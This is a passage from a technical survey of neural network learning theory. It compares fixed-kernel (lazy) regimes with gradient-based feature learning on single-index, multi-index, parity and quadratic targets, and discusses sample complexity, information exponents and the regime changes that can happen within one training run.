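Even the exact formulas require knowing much of the answer in advance. The final kernel of the linear network with one output contains β, the direction of the best linear predictor, so computing it requires solving the regression problem first. Nakamuta and Teramae's formula requires the strength of the target in every input direction. There is no such formula for ReLU networks in general, and Atanasov and colleagues had to take the final kernel from networks they had already trained.

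The "Features at Convergence" identity doesn't remove this need, because the trained network appears on both sides. It holds at every stationary point, including the useless one where all weights are zero. A recursive feature machine produces a kernel without training a network, but it has to solve a sequence of regression problems with the same inputs and targets.

Using the targets to build the kernel also complicates the theory of generalization, because standard results for kernel regression assume a kernel chosen independently of the training targets. Dou and Liang therefore add a term to their error bound. It accounts for the difference between regression with the kernel learned from the sample and regression with the kernel that unlimited data would produce. They don't bound this term for ReLU networks. Cheng and colleagues' √(d/n) result bounds a similar difference, but for linear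 recursive feature machines with white inputs.

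## What a fixed kernel cannot learn with limited data or features

The kernel of a lazy network is the same for every task, so it gives no extra weight to the input directions that matter for a particular task. This limits learning most when the target depends on only a few directions. A single-index target has the form y = g(u·x), where u is a direction and g is a function of one variable. A multi-index target, y = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), depends on a small number r of directions. A single neuron is a single-index target, and so is x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends only on the first coordinate.

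Suppose the target depends on the d-dimensional input x only through u·x, for some fixed vector u. If we knew u, we would only have to fit a function of one variable. A fixed kernel does not adapt to u, so it has to fit a function of all d coordinates, and the number of samples it needs can grow like a high power of d.

### Why the kernel spreads its weight

The tangent kernel of a wide, fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights does not change when we rotate both inputs together. Functions on the sphere are sums of spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere, harmonics of different degrees are uncorrelated. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 independent harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

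Rotations turn each harmonic into others of the same degree, so a rotation-invariant kernel must have the same eigenvalue for all harmonics of a given degree. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ is almost exactly a harmonic of degree 3, so the kernel gives it no more weight than the other 171,599 of that degree.

With n samples, a kernel method returns a combination of the n functions K(x, x_i). These functions span at most n dimensions, and neither the kernel nor the input distribution favours any direction, so on average over the training inputs they can capture at most a fraction n/171,600 of the mean square of a degree-3 harmonic. For 10,000 samples this is less than 6%, even with the best possible coefficients.

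### Polynomial limits on data and width

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a sharper version for inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d. If n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression does about as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and no other method with a rotation-invariant kernel does better. In 100 dimensions, this gives roughly the following ranges:

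| Number of samples | Best fit |
|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | linear |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | quadratic |
| 1,000,000 to 100,000,000 | cubic |

A kernel method therefore needs about a million samples to learn x₁³ − 3x₁. With far fewer, it does no better than predicting zero. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so these thresholds are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The result holds for each target, not only the hardest one. It also covers deep fully connected networks in the lazy regime, since their kernels are rotation-invariant too. Kernel ridge regression reaches the best possible error even with almost no penalty, so overfitting isn't the cause.

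To reach these limits, a kernel must give positive weight to every degree up to ℓ. The kernels of two-layer ReLU networks without biases give no weight to odd degrees from 3 upwards, because ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even one. In the lazy regime, such a network therefore can't learn x₁³ − 3x₁ from any number of samples. Shifting the ReLU by a constant generally fixes this.

With unlimited data, the width m, rather than the sample size n, limits the degree of the polynomials a model can fit. If m lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), random features can fit polynomials of degree ℓ. Linearizing the network in its hidden weights raises this to degree ℓ + 1, because each neuron then contributes d trainable parameters instead of one. With the same total number of parameters, the two models fit polynomials of about the same degree.

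In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a quadratic target in up to 100 dimensions. The linearized model learned a quadratic target but failed on a cubic one. A network with hidden weights along the coordinate axes fitted the cubic much better, which shows that good features exist. But they chose those directions from their knowledge of the target, so the result does not show that training finds such features.

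### Learning one neuron

Ghorbani and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a single neuron learns a target σ(w\*·x), with w\* of length 1, from about d log d samples under some conditions on σ. In 100 dimensions, d log d is about 460. A kernel method's error stays above a fixed positive level for any number of samples up to a fixed power of d.

For ReLU, that level is fairly low. The neuron's mean square is 0.5, and in high dimension the best linear fit leaves an error of 0.091 and the best quadratic fit leaves 0.011. The next improvement comes only at degree 4, which takes about 100 million samples in 100 dimensions. A kernel therefore needs far more data for an accurate approximation than for a rough one.

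Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved an exponential bound for Gaussian inputs. Take r random features from any fixed distribution, as long as their size isn't exponential in d, and combine them with weights u_i. There is a ReLU neuron, with a bias and input weights of length d², for which a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

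r · max|u_i| ≥ e^(cd)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or their largest weight must be exponential in d. For features that depend on the input through a random matrix, as in a standard random-feature model, the bound holds for every direction of the target neuron.

This theorem sets a much stricter accuracy requirement than the one by Ghorbani and colleagues. In 100 dimensions the target's input weight vector has norm 10,000, so unless its bias keeps it mostly inactive, its mean square is in the tens of millions, compared with an error of 1/50. The bound is therefore compatible with the rough polynomial fits above. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that large networks can learn polynomials of bounded degree, with a width that grows exponentially with the degree.

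### Too few neurons for a quadratic

Too few random features can prevent a good fit even with unlimited data. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) calculated the resulting errors for Gaussian inputs, quadratic activations and a width proportional to the input dimension d.

For large d, a random-features model with d/2 neurons leaves almost all of the mean square of the single-index target (u·x)² − 1 unexplained. A network of the same size linearized in its hidden weights leaves 25% unexplained, and a fully trained one leaves none.

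The 25% comes from the random hidden weights w_j. In the linearized model, each neuron contributes a product (w_j·x)(v_j·x), where w_j stays fixed and v_j is trainable. These products can fit every part of the target that involves the space spanned by the w_j. On average, half of u's squared length lies outside that space. The model cannot fit the part of the target that depends only on this remainder, which has 25% of the target's mean square.

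A trained network can instead turn its neurons towards u, so one neuron is enough. Ghorbani and colleagues proved a more general result for quadratic targets x·Bx, where B has no negative eigenvalues. If all output weights are fixed at 1, stochastic gradient descent with small steps and fresh samples finds the best possible fit with m neurons, which captures the m largest eigenvalues of B.

The gap between the linearized and fully trained networks closes once m reaches d, because the random weights then span the whole input space. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the gap to persist at larger widths for higher-degree polynomials. They found a similar gap for classifying two Gaussian classes with different covariances, but they compared the best possible networks and didn't prove that training finds them.

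### Parities

A parity is the product of some of the input's coordinates, each of which is +1 or −1. With uniformly random inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated. There are 27,405 parities of 4 coordinates out of 30, so a kernel method with n samples can capture on average at most a fraction n/27,405 of a randomly chosen parity. This argument doesn't assume rotation invariance, so it applies to every kernel chosen without knowing the parity.

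*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach et al., 2021) constructs a family of parity problems on which fixed kernels do little better than predicting zero, which gives a loss of ½. Any kernel that has polynomially many features, or whose predictors have polynomial norm, improves on this loss by at most an exponentially small amount. The result also covers randomly chosen kernels, including the tangent kernels of randomly initialized networks of polynomial size. Gradient descent on a suitable model does learn these problems.

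Such results often rely on a favourable input distribution. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020), half the inputs come from a distribution that depends on the parity, which helps the first gradient step pick out the relevant bits.

In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) compared two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons, trained using Adam and weight decay, to regression with the tangent kernel of a four-layer network, which they solved exactly. Predicting zero gives an error of 1.

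| Bits | Relevant bits | Samples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The kernel makes visible progress only in the second row, the only one with more samples than parities of the relevant size (4,060 parities).

### Rapid oscillation in low dimension

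Ganguli and Constantinescu's main result is about functions on a circle, so it does not depend on high dimension. The eigenvalues of the tangent kernel on the circle fall like 1/k² with frequency k at any network depth, so the squared RKHS norm of a wave of fixed height grows like k². But deep networks can produce high frequencies with few neurons. A network with L layers of two neurons each can compute a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks by repeatedly folding the input.

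The paper concludes that kernel regression needs at least on the order of 4^L samples for this sawtooth, whereas the best possible estimator for deep networks of this size needs at most about L⁴. The 4^L figure is doubtful because the proof uses a bound for the hardest function with the same RKHS norm as the sawtooth, which may not be the sawtooth. Without noise, the kernel's root-mean-square error is at most of order 2^L times the largest gap between neighbouring samples, so roughly 2^L samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. This is still exponential, but 2^L exceeds L⁴ only beyond L = 16.

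The comparison also provides little evidence about gradient training. For L above about 5, none of the networks that Ganguli and Constantinescu trained recovered the sawtooth, and they all ended up predicting nearly a constant. On smooth, low-frequency waves, the kernel did as well as a trained network or better. With 5,000 samples, its error was about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network.

### When the inputs already point the right way

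Kernels lose much less when the inputs vary most along the directions that matter. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied inputs with d₀ signal directions of variance r² and d − d₀ noise directions of variance 1, where the target depends only on the signal. The polynomial limits then apply with d replaced by an effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

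The kernel depends on x·x', and high-variance directions contribute more to this inner product. The kernel therefore emphasizes the signal without any feature learning. For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the approximate number of samples needed to fit a quadratic target, d_eff², falls quickly:

| Signal variance r² | Effective dimension | Samples for degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 |
| 16 | 64 | 4,100 |
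| 64 | 16 | 260 |

From a variance of 64 upwards, the kernel does about as well as if we had removed the noise directions by hand.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with a degree-4 polynomial of the 16 signal directions. Tangent-kernel regression had a substantially larger error than a trained network with 4,096 neurons, and its error rose faster as the signal variance fell. The network's error also rose, which the theory doesn't explain, since it bounds the error of the best possible network and that bound doesn't depend on the signal variance. The same mechanism may explain why kernels perform nearly as well as networks on some image data, where both the inputs and the labels depend mainly on low spatial frequencies.

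### A separation under every input distribution

All of the lower bounds above assume a particular input distribution. In an open problem for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Feldman and colleagues asked whether the advantage of learned features always depends on such an assumption. They measured how many fixed features a class of functions needs by its dimension complexity, the smallest number of features with which a linear classifier can represent every function in the class exactly. They asked whether a natural network and gradient method that learn a class under every input distribution must have a running time at least proportional to this number.

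The word "natural" matters because a specially built network can simulate any efficient algorithm. One such algorithm, Gaussian elimination, learns parities quickly even though their dimension complexity is exponential in d.

Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, answered no to a related question about statistical-query algorithms, which receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual samples. Patel's algorithm is specialized and doesn't train a neural network. Barzilai (October 2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, gave the same answer for a two-layer ReLU network on the same class of functions.

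In what follows, m is the number of blocks, as in Barzilai's paper, and not the network's width. The input has m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. Each block has a conjunction, which is true when certain bits have required values. The target is +1 if at least one conjunction is true and −1 otherwise. With m = 2, an example is

(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₆ and x₇ and x₈).

The dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(c₁m) for a constant c₁ > 0, or 2^Ω(m). Barzilai's algorithm reaches an expected classification error of at most ε under every input distribution, at a total cost of

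exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

Each neuron receives the bits of one block together with their negations. Training has two stages:

1. Take a single step on the hidden layer. Add fresh Gaussian noise to each neuron's bias for each sample, and compute the gradient of the logistic loss. Then move every hidden weight and bias by exactly 1 in the direction opposite to its gradient, or not at all if the gradient is zero.
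2. Fix the hidden layer and train the output weights by stochastic gradient descent, without noise and with a limit on their length. This problem is convex.

With the noise, a few neurons are active on only a small group of positive samples. Suppose such a neuron has a positive output weight and is active on two samples whose first blocks are 1001 and 1100. Both satisfy "x₁ and not x₃". The sign step adds 1 to the weight of every bit or negation that is true in at least one of the two samples. Only "not x₁" and "x₃", the two ways to violate the conjunction, are true in neither, so their weights stay near zero. Because every input makes the same number of bits and negations true, the neuron's input is now a constant minus the number of violations, apart from a small random term. The output layer can combine many such neurons to detect when there are no violations.

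If the counters work up to a count of r, the proof requires groups of about m²/r samples, and the chance that the noise selects the right group shrinks exponentially with the group's size. A larger r allows smaller groups, but turning counts into a yes-or-no answer takes a polynomial of degree about √r, and the required width grows exponentially with that degree. Setting r to about m^(4/3) makes both exponents about m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

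The separation is asymptotic. With all hidden constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the resources needed for training falls below 2^m only when m exceeds about 300 million. The dimension bound applies only to exact representation, so by itself it doesn't rule out using fewer fixed features if a few errors are allowed.

The algorithm is far from gradient flow. It changes the hidden layer only once, in a large, noisy step that discards the size of the gradient, and the network's connections already reflect the known blocks. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without added noise, can achieve a comparable separation.

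## How gradient training finds the relevant input directions, and how much data it needs

If a network's neurons turn towards the few input directions that affect the target, the network needs far fewer samples than a fixed kernel. How much data this takes depends on the target, the size of the training steps, and whether training uses each sample once or many times. The results in this section assume standard normal inputs, which vary equally in all directions, so training can identify the relevant directions only by using the targets.

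### The first gradient

Take a single-index target y = g(u·x), where u has length one, and a network whose initial output is zero. The initial errors are then −y_i, and gradient flow starts to move the hidden weights at the rate

dw_j/dt = s·a_j · (1/n) Σ_i y_i σ'(w_j·x_i) x_i.

With unlimited data, integration by parts turns the average over samples into

E[g'(u·x) σ'(w_j·x)] u + E[g(u·x) σ''(w_j·x)] w_j.

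The second term lies along w_j, so it changes only the neuron's length. The first term turns the neuron towards or away from u, depending on the sign of a_j.

To find the size of the first term, write g and σ as sums of Hermite polynomials. These are h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on, together with the constant h₀ = 1. They are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. If g has coefficients g_k, σ has coefficients c_k, and w_j has length one, the factor in front of u is

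c₁g₁ + 2c₂g₂ρ_j + 3c₃g₃ρ_j² + …, with ρ_j = w_j·u.

A random direction has an overlap ρ_j of about 1/√d with u, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. So if the target has a linear component (g₁ ≠ 0), the first term dominates, and it doesn't depend on the neuron's initial direction. When both the target and the neurons use ReLU, c₁g₁ is 0.25, while the next term is about 0.016 in 100 dimensions.

With n samples, the average also contains random noise of order √(d/n) in length, so a number of samples proportional to d is enough to make the pull towards u detectable. This is also true in the lazy regime, but there the network fits its data before the neurons move far along u.

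### The information exponent

If g₁ = 0, the pull towards u is weaker when the initial overlap is smaller. The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which g_k is not zero. It is 1 for ReLU and z³, 2 for z², and 3 for z³ − 3z, for which g₁ and g₂ are both zero.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced this number as the order of the first nonzero derivative of the population loss with respect to ρ at ρ = 0. Their results cover a single neuron with the same activation as the target, trained by online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one step per sample and never reuses a sample. After each step, they rescale the neuron's weight vector to length one.

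The sample cost follows from a short calculation. Near the start, gradient flow on the population loss gives dρ/dt ≈ Cρ^(k−1) for a constant C. Growing from 1/√d to a fixed overlap takes a constant time for k = 1, a time of order log d for k = 2, and a time of order d^((k−2)/2) for k ≥ 3. Online SGD has to cover this time in small, noisy steps:

- With step size η/d, n samples cover a time of ηn/d.
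- Each step adds noise of order η/d to the overlap. After n steps the noise has size √n·η/d, and it must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d. This requires η to be at most about √(d/n).
- The time covered is then at most √(n/d). For k ≥ 3, reaching d^((k−2)/2) takes n of order d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these orders are correct up to logarithmic factors. The neuron develops no lasting overlap with u if it sees far fewer than d samples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, or d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. With slightly more samples than this, it aligns completely with u, provided it starts with a positive overlap and the population loss falls steadily as the overlap grows. For k ≥ 2, the initial search uses almost all the data. Once the overlap is noticeable, completing the alignment takes only about d samples.

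In 100 dimensions, online SGD therefore needs about 10,000 samples to find the direction of z³ − 3z, compared with about a million for a rotation-invariant kernel. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) similarly shows that SGD on two-layer networks without the rescaling needs at least roughly d^(k−1) steps for k ≥ 2 and d steps for k = 1.

Online SGD needs fewer fresh samples when it runs on a smoothed version of the loss. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) proved in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that about d^(k/2) samples are then enough. This matches a known lower bound for methods that use the targets only through their correlations with functions of the input.

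Targets with several directions can be easier to learn than their highest-degree terms alone, because learning one direction can help training find the next. For example, x₁x₂ alone has no linear component, but in x₁ + x₁x₂ the linear term first turns the neurons towards x₁. Their overlap with x₁ then pulls them towards x₂. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in their *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models*, call this the staircase property. The amount of data needed depends on the largest number of new directions that training must find at once.

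### One large step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, calculate what a single gradient step can achieve when n, d and m grow in proportion. They take one step on the hidden weights, then fit the output weights by ridge regression on new samples. The target is a single-index function with a linear component.

They proved that this first gradient is nearly a matrix of rank one. All neurons move along the same vector,

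v = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i,

by amounts proportional to their output weights. This vector is an estimate of the linear part of the target.

A small step moves each neuron, which has an initial length of about 1, by a distance of order 1/√m. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues showed that ridge regression on the new features has the same error as regression on noisy linear features. The step improves on the initial random features, but the network still can't predict better than the best linear function of x. Rotation-invariant kernels have the same limit when n is proportional to d.

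A large step, √m times as long, moves each neuron by a distance comparable to its length. A neuron's input w_j·x is then roughly κ_j(u·x) plus random noise from its initial weights, where κ_j is proportional to a_j. Averaging over neurons with similar κ_j removes the noise and leaves a curved function of u·x. Let τ be the smallest mean squared error that such an average can reach. For bounded activations and a large enough ratio n/d, the error after ridge regression is at most

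10τ + C·(√(τd/n) + d/n)

for some constant C.

If the activation and the target are both the error function erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, then κ = √3 makes the average match the target exactly, so τ = 0 and the error falls like d/n. The best linear fit leaves an error of 0.040, about 9% of the target's mean square, however many samples there are. So with enough samples per dimension, one large step beats all these kernels. Ba and colleagues also proved an advantage for tanh, but the advantage depends on the combination of activation and target, and they expect most targets to need more than one step.

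### What a second step adds

One step moves all the neurons along a single vector, which has no systematic overlap with u when the target lacks a linear component. Higher-order parts of the gradient can reveal u, but earlier work showed that a single step then needs about d^k samples, as Moniri and Hassani (2026) note in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*.

Moniri and Hassani analysed two steps on the hidden weights, again with n, d and m in proportion. After the first step, each neuron's input contains a multiple of x·v. Expanding σ' in powers of this quantity shows that the second gradient contains the directions

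v_q = (1/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·v)^q x_i, for q = 0, 1, 2, …

The step sizes determine how many of these directions stand out from the random initial weights. If the two step sizes are m^(p₁) and m^(p₂), with exponents between 0 and ½, the second step adds p₂/(½ − p₁) new directions, rounded down. The activation is assumed to be a polynomial, and its degree may limit the number further. When p₁ + p₂ is less than ½, the second step adds none, and two steps on the same samples have the same effect as one longer step.

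Whether the new directions help depends on whether both steps use the same samples. If they do, x_i·v contains the term y_i‖x_i‖²/n, which is about (d/n)·y_i, because the weights after the first step already depend on each sample's own target. This produces a term proportional to y_i³x_i in v₂. For y = z³ − 3z, with z = u·x, the average of zy is 0 but the average of zy³ is 324. The direction v₂ therefore has an overlap of 324·(d/n)² with u, even though v is only noise.

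If the second step uses fresh samples, x_i·v doesn't contain y_i. Moniri and Hassani proved that in this case none of the new directions aligns with a target direction that has no linear component.

They tested this on the cubic target with 40,000 samples, 14,000 dimensions and 20,000 tanh neurons. When samples were reused, the singular vector for the second-largest singular value of the hidden-weight matrix aligned with u, but no singular vector did when samples were fresh. These results concern the directions of the weights, not the test error.

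### Why reusing samples lowers the cost

Bruna and Hsu explain the effect with a single sample. Suppose the loss rewards only the correlation between output and target, so that its gradient is proportional to y. A step of size η on (x, y) changes neuron j's input on that sample by

η a_j y ‖x‖² σ'(w_j·x).

The next gradient on the same sample evaluates σ' at this shifted input, so the gradient depends nonlinearly on y. Since ‖x‖² is about d, even a step size of order 1/d makes the shift noticeable. Training then behaves as if the targets were a nonlinear function of y, although the loss is unchanged.

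Such a transformation can lower the information exponent. For z³ − 3z, squaring the targets lowers it from 3 to 2, and cubing them lowers it to 1. The generative exponent is the lowest value any transformation can reach. For z², the generative exponent is still 2, because z and −z give the same target, so no function of the target can correlate with z.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that SGD with reused batches learns any polynomial single-index target from a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. For z³ − 3z, the costs compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

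| Method | Samples reused | Order of the cost | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | all, in one fit | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| One large step | no | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Online SGD | no | d² | 10,000 |
| Online SGD on a smoothed loss | no | d^1.5 | 1,000 |
| SGD with reused batches | yes | d | 100 |

Lee and colleagues trained the layers separately and reused batches on a specific schedule. They left open whether ordinary training of all the weights over many passes is equally efficient. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) studied a finite number of gradient steps on large reused batches, also with n proportional to d.

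Gradient flow on a fixed training set uses every sample at every moment. The lower bounds for online SGD therefore don't apply to it.

### How many samples per dimension

For targets such as (u·x)², the number of samples n needed is proportional to d, but this scaling doesn't determine the constant. Montanari and Wang (2026) calculated thresholds for the ratio n/d in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They trained the hidden weights by full-batch gradient descent, which reuses all the samples at every step, and kept the output weights and biases fixed.

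They divide the target's directions into easy and hard ones. A direction is hard if its coordinate averages to zero given y and the coordinates in all the other target directions. Suppose the target is the sum of two ReLU neurons, max(z₁, 0) + max(z₂, 0), where z₁ and z₂ are two coordinates of x. Swapping z₁ and z₂ flips the sign of z₁ − z₂ but leaves y and z₁ + z₂ unchanged, so z₁ − z₂ still averages to zero when we know both. Its direction is therefore hard, while the direction of z₁ + z₂ is easy. For the target (u·x)², the only relevant direction, u, is hard.

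Training proceeds in two phases. In the first, the gradient is large, and Dandi and colleagues showed that a constant number of steps can find the easy directions. Montanari and Wang proved that the hard directions remain essentially undetectable in this phase. In the second, the gradient shrinks and the network approaches a saddle point of the training loss, where its movement depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with a hard direction, the weights' small initial overlap with that direction can grow exponentially and should become noticeable after about log d steps.

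For a single neuron with output weight 1, the Hessian has the form

(1/n) Σ_i q_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where the factor q_i depends on the target y_i and the neuron's current output. With few samples per dimension, random fluctuations spread the eigenvalues so widely that they hide the effect of u. Above a certain ratio n/d, one negative eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector points partly along u.

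For y = (u·x)² without noise, the thresholds are:

| Method | Threshold for n/d | Samples for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best known efficient algorithm | 0.5 | 500 |
| One neuron with an activation close to z² near zero | about 3.6 | 3,600 |
| One GeLU neuron (a smooth version of ReLU) | about 6.0 | 6,000 |

No method can find u below 0.5, so the efficient algorithm is optimal for this target. It is a spectral method that computes an extreme eigenvector of a matrix like the Hessian above, but with the best possible q_i. In gradient descent, the activation, loss and step size determine the q_i, and there is no reason to expect these to be optimal.

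The first phase of training can also raise the threshold. For the GeLU neuron, Montanari and Wang calculated a threshold of 4.35 at initialization and 5.85 after ten steps. Starting the neuron from the optimal spectral estimate of u instead of a random direction reduced the number of samples needed about fivefold.

In experiments with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate rose sharply near the predicted thresholds. Above these thresholds, the training loss can fall long before the neuron's weights align with u, which is one possible explanation of grokking.

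Montanari and Wang proved the statements about the Hessian for any fixed number of steps. The large-time version also assumes that the limiting dynamics settle down. The claim that training then follows the negative eigenvector is a hypothesis, which the simulations support. The proofs require smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and cover either one neuron or a width that goes to infinity after n and d.

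### Training both layers together

Many of these analyses fix the output weights while the hidden layer learns. In *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) study gradient flow on both layers at once. They use an infinitely wide network with mean-field scaling and train it on the population loss, so there are no samples to reuse. The hidden weight vectors keep length one, and the output weights learn 1/ε times as fast as the hidden weights, with ε small.

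For a single-index target in high dimension, each neuron then needs only two numbers, its output weight a_j and its overlap ρ_j with u. They obey

da_j/dt = (1/ε) Σ_k c_k ρ_j^k r_k,

dρ_j/dt = a_j (1 − ρ_j²) Σ_k k c_k ρ_j^(k−1) r_k,

where r_k = g_k − c_k·(the average of aρ^k over the neurons) is the part of the kth coefficient that the network has not yet learned. In the limit of infinite dimension, every ρ_j starts at exactly zero. The neurons can therefore begin to turn only if g₁ ≠ 0, as with the first gradient above.

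Gerbelot and Mourrat proved that the network learns the constant part of the target in a time of about ε log(1/ε)/c₀², and the linear part in about √ε log(1/ε)/(4c₁g₁). If all the coefficients are 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, these times are about 0.0009 and 0.023. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had derived the same time scales earlier, without a full proof.

When the network has learned the linear part, its neurons still point mostly in directions other than u. Their overlaps with u are of order ε^(1/4), about 0.1 in this example, and the output weights have grown to order ε^(−1/4), about 10, to compensate. A good linear fit therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the neurons have aligned with u.

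The network learns the quadratic part next, on a time scale of order ε^(1/4). Berthier and colleagues had dropped the terms for the parts already learned when they conjectured how this happens. Gerbelot and Mourrat showed that these terms still matter, because the network must preserve its constant and linear fit as it changes. A small fraction of the neurons grows a lot while the others rearrange to compensate. This analysis covers only the onset of quadratic learning in a simplified system and assumes that all Hermite coefficients of the activation and the target are positive.

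### Targets with many features

If a target has many directions of unequal importance, more data makes more of them learnable. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied targets of the form

y = Σ_i v_i σ(u_i·x) + noise,

where the number of features r is proportional to d and v_i is proportional to i^(−β), with β > ½. They calculated the lowest error that any method can achieve, regardless of computing time. As n grows, the features become learnable one after another, each at a sharp threshold.

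We can recover the main exponent by balancing two errors. Estimating each learnable feature costs an error of order d/n, so r_c features cost r_c·d/n. The features that remain unlearned contribute an error of order r_c^(1−2β). The two are equal when r_c is about (n/d)^(1/(2β)), which gives a total error of order

(n/d)^(1/(2β) − 1).

For β = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error. All r features become learnable when the sample size n is of order r^(2β)·d, and beyond that point the error falls like 1/n. With β = 1, r = 100 features and d = 200 dimensions, that takes around two million samples.

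The derivation is heuristic and assumes that the activation's second Hermite coefficient is zero, as it is for tanh. Nguyen and Barbier also trained networks with Adam, a variant of SGD, over many passes through the same data. Networks with a width near r_c came close to the optimal exponents. Wider ones did worse because they fitted directions that the data could not determine.

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, found the same exponents for networks with quadratic activations, which Nguyen and Barbier's assumption excludes. Here β describes how fast the eigenvalues of the target's quadratic form decay. They analysed the weights that minimize the training loss plus weight decay, not the path of training, so the result doesn't depend on step sizes. With the best amount of weight decay, the error falls first like (n/d)^(1/(2β) −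 1) and later like d²/n. With too little weight decay, the network starts to fit the noise, and its error peaks when n is of order d². Their calculations use equations outside the range where those equations have been proved, but the results agree closely with simulations.

Learning in irrelevant directions does harm even when every sample is fresh. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) studies online SGD on both layers, with m proportional to d and one new sample per step. Each step moves all the neurons along the current input, including the part perpendicular to the target's directions. The sizes of these movements are correlated across neurons, so the neurons come to share random directions, and averaging over the neurons no longer cancels the resulting noise.

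Demir and Doğan ran simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 ReLU neurons, and computed the inner products between the perpendicular parts of the hidden weights. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these inner products rose from about 4 to 63 during training. Freezing the directions of the perpendicular parts while training everything else lowered the test error. Their theory assumes smooth, bounded activations, so the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

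## How a single training run can change regime

The output scale and the initial weights determine the regime at the start of training, but a run can change regime later. A network that has learned the relevant directions can lose them while it fits noise, and a lazy network can begin to learn features long after it has fitted its training data.

### Three periods of one run

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) studied gradient flow on both layers under mean-field scaling, s = 1/m. The hidden weight vectors keep length one, and all the output weights start at the same value. The inputs are standard normal, and the targets are a single-index function g(u·x) plus noise of standard deviation τ. The ratio of samples to hidden weights, n/(md), stays fixed as both grow. It is 0.3 in their main examples, so the network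 has about three times as many hidden weights as samples and can fit the noise.

In mean-field time, training then goes through three periods:

- **Up to times of order 1**, the neurons turn towards u, and the training and test errors fall together. The mean-field limit describes this period well.
- **Between order 1 and order m**, the training error falls slowly. The gap between the two errors grows but remains small.
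- **From order m onwards**, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel doesn't depend on the data.

In one of their examples, the activation equals g, which is mostly linear with a smaller cubic part, and τ = 0.3. The test error, defined as half the mean squared error, approaches the noise floor of 0.045 in the first period. Their formula for the kernel method gives a test error between 0.13 and 0.15 at the end.

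### How fitting noise undoes the features

The output weights must grow before the network can fit the noise. A theorem by Bartlett implies that fitting pure noise requires output weights whose average size is at least a constant times τ√(n/d). For 10,000 neurons and the values above, n/d is 3,000 and τ√(n/d) is about 16. Since n/d is proportional to m, the output weights must reach order √m. Each neuron's contribution s·a_j σ(w_j·x) then has size 1/√m, as under NTK scaling, although s hasn't changed.

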